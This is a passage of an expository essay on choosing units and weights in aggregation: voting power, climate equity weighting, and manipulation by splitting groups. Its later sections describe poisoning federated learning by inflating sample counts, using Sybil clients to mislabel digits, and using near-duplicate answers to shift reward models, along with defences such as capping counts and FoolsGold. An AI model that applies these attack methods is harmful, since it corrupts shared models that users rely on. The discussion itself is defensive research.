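where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. The probability is 8% in a group of 101 and 0.8% in a group of 10,001. It falls with the square root of n because the typical gap between yes and no votes grows with the square root of n, so an exact tie becomes less likely.

A person's influence on the final decision is this probability times the chance that the group's vote decides the result. If the group's chance of deciding the result is proportional to its weight w, each person's influence is proportional to w/√n, so everyone has equal influence when w is proportional to √n.

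If a coin toss settles ties, a member of a group of 80 decides its vote with probability 8.9%, and a member of a group of 20 does so with probability 17.6%. To cancel this difference, the larger group needs about twice the weight of the smaller one, so the weights are about 2/3 and 1/3. Weights proportional to size, 0.8 and 0.2, would make each member of the larger group about twice as influential as each member of the smaller one.

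But in an ordinary weighted vote between only these two groups, the one with 2/3 of the weight would always win. Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 equalise influence if they are the groups' chances of being drawn to make the decision. In a vote, the law works only with many groups and a suitable threshold, because weight and influence can differ greatly. In the first Council, from 1958, Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the executive needed 12 of the 17 votes. The other states all had an even number of votes, so they could never total exactly 11, and Luxembourg's vote could never change the result.

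The Polish scientists Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski proposed the Jagiellonian Compromise for the Council to deal with this problem. It gives each state a weight proportional to the square root of its population and sets the threshold for passing a vote so that each state's influence closely matches its weight. Germany would have about 10% of the total weight, compared with 18.6% of the EU's population and 13.3% of the seats in Parliament.

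### When voters move together

Under the coin-toss assumption, the winning side in an election with a million voters would get less than 50.1% of the vote about 95% of the time. Real elections are rarely so close, because news, parties and economic conditions move many voters in the same direction.

Suppose instead that on each question every voter says yes with the same probability q, and that q is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. All numbers of yes votes are then equally likely, and each person in a group of n has a 1/n chance of deciding the group's vote, which is 1.25% in the group of 80 and 5% in the group of 20. Weights proportional to group size now give everyone equal influence, while square-root weights would give each member of the smaller group twice the influence of each member of the larger one.

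Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested the coin-toss model in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, using election results from the United States and Europe. Under this model, an electorate four times as large would typically have half the winning margin in percentage points. They found that the model predicts too many close results in large electorates, and that the chance of casting a decisive vote is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters. They concluded that weights proportional to size are basically fair.

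These were mostly contests between parties or candidates, and opinions on a fishing quota might be less correlated than votes for a president. Defenders of Penrose's law, such as Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover, also argue that a constitution should ignore current patterns of opinion, which may change. This aim is reasonable, but treating every value of q as equally likely also ignores current opinion, and it leads to proportional weights. The coin-toss model instead assumes that q is exactly 1/2 on every question, which is a strong claim about unknown future disputes.

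### How alike a group's members are

Equal influence may also be the wrong goal, since influence matters little to someone who doesn't care about the result. In *On the Weights of Nations*, Barberà and Jackson (2006) look for the weights that maximise everyone's total expected welfare, and find that a group's weight should be the total amount its members can expect to gain, on balance, when their representative's side wins.

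If each person gains 1 from winning and loses 1 from losing, this is the expected difference between the number of people in the group's majority and the number in its minority. It depends on how much the members agree. The next table shows it for the groups of 80 and 20. A block is a set of people who always agree with one another, and different blocks vote independently.

| Opinions within the groups | Expected lead, group of 80 | Expected lead, group of 20 | Best weights |
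|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone independent | 7.1 | 3.5 | 67% and 33% |
| Blocks of five people | 15.7 | 7.5 | 68% and 32% |
| Four equal blocks in each group | 30 | 7.5 | 80% and 20% |
| Each group unanimous | 80 | 20 | 80% and 20% |
| Larger group independent, smaller unanimous | 7.1 | 20 | 26% and 74% |

The best weights are proportional to the square root of population if larger groups contain more blocks of the same size. They are proportional to population itself if every group has the same number of blocks, including when all members of a group agree and so form one block.

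In the last row, the smaller group should have almost three times the weight of the larger one. When the 80 people split 44 to 36, their representative's victory benefits only eight more people than it harms, while a victory for the smaller group benefits all 20. A formula based only on population can't account for how divided each group is.

Agreement had the opposite effect in the earlier argument about Polis groups, where votes counted as evidence about a fact. Here votes express interests, so an organiser has to decide whether people's votes give evidence or express interests before using either formula.

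The result is hard to apply in a constitution because agreement within a country varies by subject. A country might be united on fishing and divided on migration, so the best weights would change from one vote to the next. Weights based on agreement would also give governments a reason to make their citizens look more united than they are.

### Diminishing returns to winning

Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues (2013) give a different argument for degressive weights in *Optimal Apportionment*. They assume that a person's welfare depends on how often collective decisions match that person's wishes, and that each additional success adds less than the one before. With proportional weights, people in a large state win more often because their representative has more votes. One more success is therefore worth less to each of them than to someone in a small state, so total welfare rises if the large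 state gets somewhat less weight per person than the small one.

The strength of this effect depends on how fast the returns diminish, which is unspecified in the argument. The argument also relies on successes being comparable, but the number of wins is a poor measure of welfare for someone who has won nine minor votes and lost the one that mattered.

This reasoning is close to that of the power mean. Suppose the groups of 80 and 20 are each unanimous and always want opposite things. A policy gives the larger group its way in a share x of disputes and the smaller group in the rest, and each person's reward is the share that goes their way. With weights w_1 and w_2, the power mean is highest when

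x/(1 − x) = (w_1/w_2)^(1/(1 − p))

for any p below 1. The next table gives the smaller group's share of wins.

| p | Size-proportional weights (0.8 and 0.2) | Square-root weights (2/3 and 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6% | 20% |
| 0 | 20% | 33% |
| −1 | 33% | 41% |
| −3 | 41% | 46% |

At p = −1, a developer who weights the groups by size gives them 67% and 33% of the wins, the same division as Penrose's weights. Inequality aversion produces this division without any reduction in the larger group's weight. Adding square-root weights would correct for size a second time and raise the smaller group's share to 41%, the same share as lowering p to −3 would give.

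### Graded rewards in place of votes

Square-root weights compensate for information that a representative's yes-or-no vote leaves out, so a developer who knows how much each person gains has much less need for them. Suppose the 80 people split 44 to 36 in favour of policy A, the 20 all prefer policy B, and everyone gets a reward of 1 from their preferred policy and 0 from the other. If the two representatives' votes are weighted by group size, A wins. If the groups' average rewards are weighted the same way, A scores 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44 and B scores 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.56, so B wins at p = 1.

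Barberà and Jackson's result becomes relevant again if the training data contain only each group's favourite answer to a question, as in the test of group-robust training with five countries. A developer could then give divided countries less weight on that question, but keeping the original percentages would be simpler and preserve more information.

Parliament's minimum number of seats per country is also less useful for an AI objective. Malta needs several seats because a seat cannot be divided between parties, but a developer can give a small group a weight of 0.1% and still divide that weight among many viewpoints within the group. The developer may need a minimum amount of data from the group to estimate its rewards accurately, but that doesn't require giving the group a larger weight.

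## Countries or persons in world inequality and carbon prices

Measured world inequality also depends on whether one counts countries or people. *Inequality and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Anthoff and Emmerling, 2016) summarises three measures that the economist Branko Milanovic distinguished in 2005. The first compares countries' average incomes and counts every country once, so its units are countries with group-equal weights. The second compares the same averages but weights each country by its population, which makes the weights size-proportional. The third compares individual people's incomes, wherever they live, so its units are persons.

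Inequality can rise by one of the three measures and fall by another. Suppose a world has one country of 80 people and two of 10 people each. At first, everyone has an income of 2 except in one of the small countries, where everyone has 10. The rich country's average then grows to 14 and the large country's to 4, while the poor small country stays at 2. In the large country, half the people now have 6 and the other half still have 2. The table gives the Gini coefficient on a scale from 0 to 1.

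| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Countries counted equally | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Countries weighted by population | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Persons | 0.26 | 0.36 |

Something like this happened in the 1980s and 1990s, when the first measure rose and the second fell. Anthoff and Emmerling attribute the fall mainly to China's rapid growth. China then had about a fifth of the world's people but was only one of well over a hundred countries, so its growth had little effect on the first measure. After 2000 the second measure kept falling even with China excluded, partly because India was also growing fast. The trend in the third is less clear, because inequality may have risen within countries.

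The level of inequality also depends on the units. *Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and carbon prices* (Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues, 2015) divides the world into 12 regions. The Gini coefficient is 0.55 when everyone is given the average income of their region, and 0.65 when each region is split into five income groups of equal size, which still leaves out inequality within each group. The more detailed model in *Within-country inequality and the shaping of a just global climate policy* (Young-Brun, Dennig and colleagues, 2025) covers 179 countries, each split into tenths, and gives a coefficient for consumption of just under 0.60 in 2020.

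### Equity weighting

In climate economics, the choice of units affects a price. The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in money, of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The conventional method adds up losses around the world and treats a dollar lost in Mozambique like a dollar lost in the United States. Equity weighting instead multiplies each loss by

(reference income / income of the person who bears the loss)^η

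where η (eta) is the inequality aversion on Atkinson's scale, so η = 1 − p. A power mean of incomes gives low incomes the same priority. For someone with a tenth of the reference income, a lost dollar counts as 5 dollars if η is 0.7, 25 if it is 1.4 and 100 if it is 2.

Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek, in *Inequality Aversion for Climate Policy*, collected 435 estimates of η from 24 studies of public policies and survey choices. Estimates based on a country's whole tax system or income distribution were mostly between 1 and 2. Those based on transfers from one specified group to another, especially foreign aid, were usually below 1. So governments appear to care less about inequality across borders than at home. But tax and aid budgets also reflect who has political power, and Del Campo and colleagues call it a "heroic assumption" that existing policies show what is good.

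The US government adopted guidelines in 2023 that allowed agencies to use equity weights and suggested an η of 1.4. Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) calculated that an η of 1.4 would multiply the social cost of carbon by nearly 8, using countries as the units and the median US income as the reference. An η of 2 would multiply it by more than 25. The increase is large because losses to people with incomes below the US median get a weight above 1, and more than 90% of the world's people have incomes that low.

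A different reference income would change these figures but not whether a policy passes, provided that the same weighting applies to costs and benefits. Suppose a policy costs Americans $5 and saves $1 for people with a tenth of their income. With η = 1 and American income as the reference, the benefit counts as $10, which exceeds the $5 cost. With the poorer people's income as the reference, the benefit counts as $1 and the cost as $0.50, so the policy still passes. It would be a mistake to compare a benefit weighted into American dollars with an unweighted cost to much poorer people.

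A calculation can also have weights when it appears to have none. *Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon* (Bressler, 2025) estimates that 83% of the deaths from an extra tonne of emissions occur in low and lower-middle-income countries. The US Environmental Protection Agency's method values each death in proportion to the income of the country where it occurs, which gives a social cost of $237 a tonne. Valuing all lives equally, but leaving other losses unweighted, raises this to $380. Full equity weighting gives $3,567, although the model predicts the same deaths and damage in all three cases.

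### One region with two people

Equity weights based on average incomes don't account for poor people in rich or middle-income regions. Suppose a region has two people, with incomes of 1 and 9, and climate damage costs them 0.2 in total. With logarithmic utility (η = 1 and p = 0), someone whose income falls from c to d loses ln(c/d) in welfare. If the model contains only the region's average income of 5, each person's income seems to fall from 5 to 4.9, and the total welfare loss is 2 × ln(5/4.9), or about 0.04.

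If the model contains both people and each loses 0.1, the poorer one loses ln(1/0.9) = 0.105 and the richer one ln(9/8.9) = 0.011. The total is about 0.12, nearly three times as much. The next table compares this with two other ways of dividing the same damage. Its last column gives the largest total cost the region should accept to prevent the damage, if the two people share the cost in proportion to income.

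| How the damage falls | Loss at income 1 | Loss at income 9 | Welfare loss | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to income | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Equally | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| In inverse proportion to income | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

In the first row, splitting the region makes no difference. Each person loses 2% of their income, and with logarithmic utility a 2% loss is equally bad at any income. Anthoff and Emmerling point out that this special case could justify the usual practice of working with regional averages.

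With η = 2, splitting the region in this example multiplies the weight of proportional damage by 2.8, and it multiplies the weight of a proportional cost of cutting emissions by the same factor. The factor cancels, so the region should still pay no more than 0.20. Dividing a region therefore changes the best policy mainly when the damage and the cost fall on different people.

### Splitting the regions of a climate model

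Dennig and colleagues tested this with RICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model for finding the best carbon price, meaning the charge per tonne at which cutting emissions further would cost more than it is worth. They split each of the model's 12 regions into income fifths and kept Nordhaus's η of 2. They required one carbon price for the whole world and assumed that people pay for emission cuts in proportion to income.

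When damage was also proportional to income, the best carbon price was very similar to the price without the split. *The comparative importance for optimal climate policy of discounting, inequalities and catastrophes* reports the same result from the same model. When everyone in a region bore an equal share of the damage, the price was significantly higher. When damage was inversely proportional to income, the price rose to about what the model gives without the split under the economist Nicholas Stern's assumptions about the future.

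Dividing the regions changed the carbon price a lot, about as much as replacing Nordhaus's assumptions about discounting with Stern's. Economists commonly discount future losses at a yearly rate of ρ + ηg, where ρ is the discount for time alone and g is the growth rate of incomes. Nordhaus used ρ = 1.5% and η = 2, while Stern used ρ = 0.1% and η = 1. If incomes grow by 2% a year, the rates are 5.5% and 2.1%, so a dollar lost in 100 years counts as about half a cent under Nordhaus's assumptions and about 12 cents under Stern's.

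The split also undermines a common reason for discounting, that people in the future will be richer. In the undivided model, average consumption keeps growing in every region. With inversely proportional damage, the poorest fifth in Africa would not grow richer even under the carbon price that is optimal in the undivided model, so their losses should not be discounted as if they would.

The result depends on how damage is distributed across incomes, and the evidence on that is limited. Dennig and colleagues say it suggests that the poor lose a larger share of their income. One estimate for tropical storms implies that someone with 10% more income suffers about 4% more damage, which lies between the first two rows of the table. The assumption about costs also matters. If a carbon tax took a larger share of poor people's income because they spend more of it on energy, the best price would be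 lower.

Governments could in principle protect the poor by redistributing income instead. Dennig and colleagues calculate that every region would need a 65% flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally among its residents, to bring the carbon price for equally shared damage back down to the undivided model's level. They assume the tax would not discourage work, so the rate needed in practice would probably be higher.

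Young-Brun and colleagues compare ways of sharing the revenue from a carbon price, with the goal fixed at 2°C of warming. An equal payment to everyone in the world raises inequality-adjusted consumption by up to 15% compared with no climate policy. Compensating low-income countries for climate damage and sharing the rest within countries raises it by up to 5%. A model with one average person per country would miss much of this gain, because a payment equal to the average tax bill still helps anyone who pays less tax than average.

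### How much finer detail changes the estimate

Prest and colleagues expect that a model with units smaller than countries would give a still higher weighted social cost, but they don't estimate the difference. In an earlier paper, *Equity weighting and the marginal damage costs of climate change*, Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol found that using countries instead of large regions could more than double the estimated cost, depending on how income is distributed within regions.

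Anthoff and Emmerling provide a formula that shows where the difference comes from. Let I be the Atkinson index of inequality among the countries of a region, and suppose that damage is proportional to income raised to the power α. If incomes follow a log-normal distribution, a common approximation, then splitting the region multiplies the weight of its damage by

(1 − I)^(2α − η − 1)

Here, η is aversion to inequality between people alive at the same time, which Anthoff and Emmerling separate from aversion to inequality over time.

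With η at 0.7, they put I at 0.241 for Africa and 0.007 for the region made up mostly of China. If everyone in a region suffers the same damage (α = 0), dividing Africa into countries raises its weight by 60%, while dividing the mostly Chinese region, whose members have similar incomes, raises its weight by only about 1%.

Finer detail can also lower the estimate. If damage is proportional to income (α = 1), the exponent is 0.3, and dividing Africa into countries reduces the weight of its damage by about 8%, because most of the damage then falls on the richer countries and an η below 1 is too low to offset this.

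### Negishi weights

A model that maximises the total welfare of all regions would move income from rich regions to poor ones until incomes were equal. Many climate models prevent this with Negishi weights. For an aversion of η, an extra dollar adds to a region's welfare in proportion to income^(−η), and the Negishi weight on that welfare is proportional to income^η. The two factors cancel, so an extra dollar counts the same in every region and moving income between regions doesn't raise the weighted total.

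With logarithmic utility, the richer person in the two-person region gets nine times the weight of the poorer one. If each loses 0.1, the weighted welfare loss is 0.105 + 9 × 0.011, or about 0.21. It is 0.20 if the damage is proportional to income and 0.22 if it is inversely proportional. The calculation is almost the same as adding up the money lost, and for very small losses the three figures would be identical.

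Any power mean can lose its inequality aversion in this way. With p = −1 and size-proportional weights, the 20 people in T, who have a reward of 2 under policy X, have 20% of the weight. Negishi weights calculated at X would cut this to 1.5%, and an extra point would then count the same for a person in T as for a person with 8. Someone who read only the exponent would wrongly think the objective favoured people with low rewards.

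Negishi proved in 1960 that, with suitable weights of this kind, the maximum matches the outcome of a competitive market. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, explains that climate modellers also used these weights because they considered large transfers between regions politically unrealistic and wanted a single carbon price, which cuts emissions at the lowest total monetary cost.

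Critics object that the weights do much more than rule out transfers. Elizabeth Stanton and colleagues, whom Lang quotes, wrote that such models work as if "human welfare is more valuable in the richer parts of the world". Stanton also finds the models inconsistent because they treat a dollar as worth less to richer people when comparing generations but not regions. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* (2016) adds that even if redistribution will never happen, a good policy would still count its effects on each person's welfare equally.

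Nordhaus defends the maximisation as a way to simulate markets, not to show what a world planner should do. If the existing distribution of income is unacceptable, he writes, the result has "no compelling normative properties". This position is coherent if the aim is to predict what markets would do, but it means he can't claim that the resulting carbon price is the best one for the world. Dennig and colleagues avoid the problem by forbidding transfers between regions in the model, so the weights no longer have to prevent them.

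Lang used the RICE model to measure how the weights affect carbon prices and emissions. Counting everyone's welfare equally raises the 2025 carbon price by about 15% compared with Negishi weights when transfers are forbidden and the whole world has one price. If prices can differ between regions, they are higher in rich regions and lower in poor ones, and total emissions are 21% lower.

Equal weights could instead have lowered the price. Lang shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, the price with Negishi weights is an average of the regions' preferred prices weighted by income, while the price with equal weights is approximately the same average weighted by population. Suppose a rich region has 20% of the people and 80% of the income and prefers a price of $40, while a poor region prefers $90. The income-weighted price is $50 and the population-weighted price is $80. If the preferences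 were reversed, switching to equal weights would lower the price from $80 to $50. In RICE, equal weights raise the price mainly because of Africa, which has the highest damage from an extra tonne, the fastest population growth, and a preferred price more than twice that of the United States.

The 15% increase is much smaller than the eightfold increase that Prest and colleagues found, partly because they expressed the damage in terms of losses to Americans, whose dollars get a low weight. Lang's single price also makes poor regions pay to cut their own emissions, and equal weighting increases the weight on those costs as well as on the damage. Lang's calculation counts people equally, but it assigns everyone in a region the same average consumption, so it doesn't account for how poor the poorest people are.

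## Splitting, copying and merging groups to gain influence

In the cases so far, developers, organisers and economists mostly chose units to suit their data or their idea of fairness. An interested party can also redraw the units to gain influence. Whether this works depends on the weights, the exponent p and who controls the list of participants.

### Three ways to redraw a group

Suppose groups G and H have 50 people each, and a developer compares policies by the plain average of the two groups' rewards. Policy A gives G a reward of 7 and H a reward of 4, while policy B gives them 5 and 7. B wins by 6 to 5.5. G's members then register as two groups of 25 with identical interests. If every group has equal weight, G's total weight rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A now scores 6 and B about 5.67, so A wins, even though G's membership and everyone's preferences are unchanged.

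Size-proportional weights prevent this, because each half of G gets half of G's weight, as weighted decomposability requires. The max-min objective prevents it too, since listing the same reward twice doesn't change the minimum.

Splitting a group along an internal disagreement has a different effect. Suppose half of G has a reward of 6, the other half has 2, and everyone in H has 3. G's average is 4, so the objective treats the worse-off half as if its members had 4. If that half becomes a separate unit, its priority depends on its actual reward of 2.

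The next table shows how three moves change the influence of the people who make them, relative to H's influence. In the first row, everyone in G has a reward of 4. The move in the third row reverses the move in the second.

| Move | Size-proportional, p = −1 | Group-equal, p = −1 | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| G splits into identical halves | unchanged | doubles | unchanged |
| The half with 2 leaves G | 4 times as much | 8 times as much | goes from no influence to setting the minimum |
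| The half with 2 merges with the half with 6 | a quarter as much | an eighth as much | goes from setting the minimum to no influence |

A badly served part of a group therefore gains by splitting off under all three objectives when p is below 1, although under max-min it gains only if it becomes the worst-served unit. At p = 1, it gains nothing with size-proportional weights, but its influence still doubles with group-equal weights. Such a split isn't necessarily manipulation, because it reveals inequality that the group average had hidden.

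The merger hurts the badly served half but helps the other half. With size-proportional weights at p = −1, the people with 6 get 2.25 times as much influence as before, because the objective now treats them as if they had 4. A well-served group therefore has a reason to absorb a badly served one and use their lower joint average to ask for more.

Group-equal weights can also lead groups to split in response to each other. If H splits in two as well, both sides are back to 1/2. If everyone keeps splitting until each unit is one person, the equal weights become size-proportional. Degressive weights also reward splitting. With square-root weights, a group that divides into four equal parts doubles its total weight, and under the Cambridge Compromise a medium-sized state that split in two would gain about five seats. Countries can rarely split, but an online group may only need to fill in a second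 registration form. Where software decides how many groups there are, as in Polis, members would have to change how they vote to split their group.

### Splitting in a weighted vote

In a vote with a threshold, splitting a group can change its measured power even if its total weight stays the same. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with three voters who have two votes each. If a proposal needs all six votes, each voter has a third of the power. If one of them splits into two voters with one vote each, all four voters still have to agree, so each has a quarter of the power and the two new voters together have half.

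If a proposal needs five votes, the same split cuts the group's power from 1/3 to 1/6, but if it needs four, the group's power stays the same. These figures use the Shapley–Shubik index, which measures how often a voter completes a winning coalition when voters join in random order. Splitting in two can at most double a voter's power on this index, but it can divide it by as much as (n + 1)/2, where n is the number of voters before the split.

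Absorbing another voter always raises a voter's power on the Shapley–Shubik index, but can lower it on the Banzhaf index, which treats all coalitions as equally likely. On the Banzhaf index, absorbing a small voter can also help more than absorbing a big one.

Finding out whether a group can gain influence by splitting is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Rey and Rothe (2013), in *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time*, show that the problem is probably even harder for some measures of influence, including the Shapley–Shubik index. This difficulty is weak protection against manipulation, because Aziz and colleagues also show that the problem becomes manageable when the weights are small numbers.

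A group can gain measured power without gaining real influence. If the two halves always vote together, every proposal has the same result as before the split. When a proposal needs all six votes, the group could already block it, and the index rises only because the group now holds two vetoes. The group does benefit from splitting if an organisation divides money or other benefits according to the index, which is the use Aziz and colleagues have in mind.

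### Influence in proportion to numbers

Interested parties can also misreport their preferences. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, try to limit what a group can gain this way. Their first example has two answers and two groups of nearly equal size, with slightly more than half of the people preferring the first answer. RLHF without the usual penalty for differing from the earlier model always gives the first answer. So does Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in direct comparisons. If a few people switch to preferring the second answer, both methods always give that one instead.

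Their alternative is a lottery over answers, not a power mean. It is meant to produce the same division that the geometric mean gave the opposed groups of 80 and 20, where each group's share was proportional to its size.

A group in this framework is everyone with the same favourite answer. The first new axiom, population-proportional alignment, requires the probability of each group's favourite to be at least α times the group's share of the population, so α = 1 means exact proportionality. The second, population-bounded manipulability, allows a group that misreports to obtain a probability of at most γ_1 w + γ_2 for its favourite. Here w is the group's true share, γ_1 is positive, and γ_1 and γ_2 add up to 1, so only a group that contains the whole population could make its favourite certain.

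Choosing a random person's favourite answer would satisfy both axioms perfectly, but the number of people who have each favourite can't be determined from pooled comparisons without group labels. Suppose a third of a population ranks three answers A, B, C, a third ranks them B, A, C, and a third ranks them C, A, B. In a second population, two thirds rank them A, B, C and the rest rank them C, B, A. In both, A beats B, A beats C and B beats C with 67% of the votes, but B is the favourite of a third of the first population and of nobody in the second.

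The comparisons do set an upper limit on the share of people who favour each answer. Everyone whose favourite is B prefers it to every other answer, so their share can't exceed B's worst result in any comparison, which is 1/3. The limits for A and C are 2/3 and 1/3. Kim, Zhang and colleagues make each answer's probability proportional to its limit, which gives A 50%, B 25% and C 25%. In both populations, every group gets at least 75% of its proportional share. In the second, however, B gets 25% although it is nobody's favourite.

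The method also reduces the benefit of lying. Suppose 30% of people rank the answers A, B, C, 45% rank them B, A, C, and 25% rank them C, A, B. A has the highest Borda score, so RLHF chooses it. If the second group falsely ranks A last, B gets the highest score and RLHF always chooses it. Under the proportional method, the same lie raises B's probability only from 36% to 45%, the group's true share. In general, a group with share w can't raise its favourite's probability above (w + 1)/2, although this limit is still 60% for a group of 20%.

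Proportionality makes popular answers less likely. Kim, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF's recommendations beat a random film in 78% of comparisons, but its α was zero because RLHF never recommended some groups' favourites. The proportional method won 60% of comparisons, with an α of 0.49. A parameter β moves the method towards answers with broader support. At β = 1, misreporting raised the probability of recommending a group's favourite by an average of less than 0.1 percentage points, compared with 6.1 under RLHF.

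The results for language models were weaker. On questions about ten colours, a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model reached an α of only 0.09, compared with zero for direct preference optimisation. The α values were 0.50 and 0.38 when groups preferred different styles of answer, and 0.14 and 0.13 when they preferred different levels of expertise. Part of the difficulty is unavoidable, because no method that uses only pooled comparisons can guarantee an α above 2/M for M answers.

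The bound on manipulation covers lies by a group of fixed size, so it does not apply when a group invents members. If 20 people out of 100 create 20 false accounts, their apparent share rises from 20% to 33%, and if there are only two answers, the probability of their favourite rises by the same amount. Under majority rule, the first 60 false accounts would gain them nothing, but the 61st would make their favourite win. Proportional influence therefore makes a false account matter less near a tie but more elsewhere.

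### False clients and inflated counts

A group gains influence by inventing members if weights are proportional to group size, and by inventing groups if every group has equal weight. Under max-min, extra copies of a group have no effect, but one invented group that reports very low rewards can decide the result.

Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020), in *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, tested how much one client can damage federated averaging by inflating its sample count. In one experiment, 100 clients shared 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and an attacker claimed to have 10 million, enough for more than 99% of the weight. Accuracy fell quickly, even when the server replaced the average with a median or left out extreme values.

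Their remedy is to cap the reported counts. The server uses the highest cap at which the 10% of clients with the largest counts have at most half of the total weight. Combined with a median or an average that excludes extreme values, capping withstood attacks by 10% of the clients, and it reduced accuracy only slightly when all clients were honest.

However, a cap changes whom the model serves. In the earlier example of hospitals with 8,000, 1,500 and 500 records, a cap of 1,500 would reduce the largest hospital's weight from 80% to 43%. That hospital would then have a reason to split into five clients with 1,600 records each, which would raise its weight to 79%.

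Counting clients equally is no safer. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) trained a model with ten honest clients, each holding images of a different digit, then added false clients that labelled images of 1 as 7. With one false client, the model misclassified 36% of 1s as 7s. With two, it misclassified 96%, because the two outweighed the only honest client with images of 1. Fung and colleagues also point out that a client can inflate its sample count by cloning its data.

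Their defence, FoolsGold, assumes that false clients with a common aim send more similar updates than honest clients do. The server adds up each client's updates over time and compares the directions of these totals to measure how similar the clients are. A client's weight starts at 1 minus its highest similarity to any other client. The server then rescales the weights so that the most distinctive client has a weight of 1, and widens the gaps between the weights. For example, two clients with a similarity of 0.9 start with weights of 0.1. If the most distinctive client starts at 0.8, the later steps reduce the similar pair's weights to zero.

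FoolsGold stopped an attack by 990 false clients against ten honest ones. It did worst against a single attacker, because it identifies attackers by their similarity to one another.

### When sincere people agree

The same defence can penalise honest people who agree. Suppose six people out of ten want the same thing and the other four each want something different. The six have 60% of the weight if everyone counts equally, but only 20% if people with identical views must share one person's weight. The second rule is group-equal weighting with each distinct opinion as a group. FoolsGold can give the six no weight at all.

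Fung and colleagues acknowledge the risk, and in one of their tests the server mistook an honest client for the attacker's accomplice. FoolsGold therefore includes a pardoning step, which *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) describes as an effort to reduce false positives. If client i resembles client j, but j resembles some other client even more, the server lowers i's similarity score. This helps an honest client that happens to resemble a group of copies, but not two sincere people who are each other's closest match.

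Attackers can also disguise their similarity. Fung and colleagues describe two attackers who generate the same random noise. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the updates look different but their sum is unchanged. Honest people who agree have no reason to disguise their similarity, so the defence may catch them more easily than it catches a careful attacker.

Weights based on dissimilarity can still be useful when the aim is to serve unusual clients. In *Fair Federated Medical Image Segmentation via Client Contribution Estimation*, Jiang, Roth and colleagues (2023) give a client more weight if its updates point in a different direction from the others' and if a model built without it does badly on its images. In tests on retinal images from six sources, accuracy for the source that federated averaging served worst rose from 41 to 57 out of 100, and the average over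 all sources rose from 78 to 83. Within ten rounds, a separate measure identified a client that had repeated one image. But a client with mislabelled images might also look unusual, and Jiang and colleagues leave noisy data and malicious clients to future work.

In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026) learn the clients' weights as part of training. For preference data, checking identities is a better defence than looking for agreement, because it doesn't make a person's weight depend on their opinions. But Werthenbach and Pouwelse note that admission controls are often inconvenient or require an invitation, which can slow adoption.

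### Copies of answers

An interested party could copy answers instead of people. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that adding near-duplicate answers can change a reward model even if the annotators and their opinions stay the same. This happens because an ordinary reward model ranks answers by Borda score, which depends on the other answers in the dataset.

Their case study used a language model to write descriptions of Paris that focused on romance, art or food. The same model simulated three types of annotator. The first type, 40% of the population, liked romance best, then art, then food. The other two types each made up 30%. One preferred food, then romance, then art, and the other preferred art, then food, then romance. A second dataset added descriptions that focused on restaurants, which are similar to those about food.

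The next table shows the average win rates if each annotator always follows these preferences and treats food and restaurants as equally good.

| Topic | Without restaurants | With restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 55% | 50% |
| Art | 50% | 57% |
| Food | 45% | 47% |
| Restaurants | – | 47% |

Art usually beats food, and food usually beats romance, so adding a second version of food helps art and hurts romance. The trained reward models changed in the same way, giving romance the highest reward with the original dataset and art the highest after the addition.

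The remedy is to give similar answers less weight in training. Procaccia and colleagues represent each answer as a point in a space of possible answers. An answer's weight is the share of that space closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. When a near-copy is added, it and the original split roughly the weight that the original had. If food and restaurants each had half a share in the example, romance would again average 55% and art 50%. In the case study, adding the restaurant descriptions hardly changed the weighted method's rewards for the three topics.

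Procaccia and colleagues prove that their method, unlike the standard one, is robust to near-duplicates. The proof assumes many comparisons between every pair of answers, which is unrealistic when a language model writes new answers for each comparison. They do not establish how common harmful duplicates are in practice.

A group that can't gain much by misreporting might still gain by submitting several versions of its favourite answer. If restaurants weren't an option, the proportional method of Kim, Zhang and colleagues would give romance, art and food exactly their shares of 40%, 30% and 30%. Restaurants would have the same upper limit as food, so adding them would raise the combined probability of food and restaurants from 30% to 46%.

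The weighting remedy does not extend directly to annotators. The algorithm's input doesn't include who made each choice, so someone with a hundred accounts could still change every win rate. A developer who kept the annotators' identities could measure how similar their choices are and divide the weight among those who agree. But this would repeat FoolsGold's mistake, because people with the same preferences, unlike copies of an answer, each have to be served. Dividing the weight makes sense only if there is other evidence that several accounts belong to one person.
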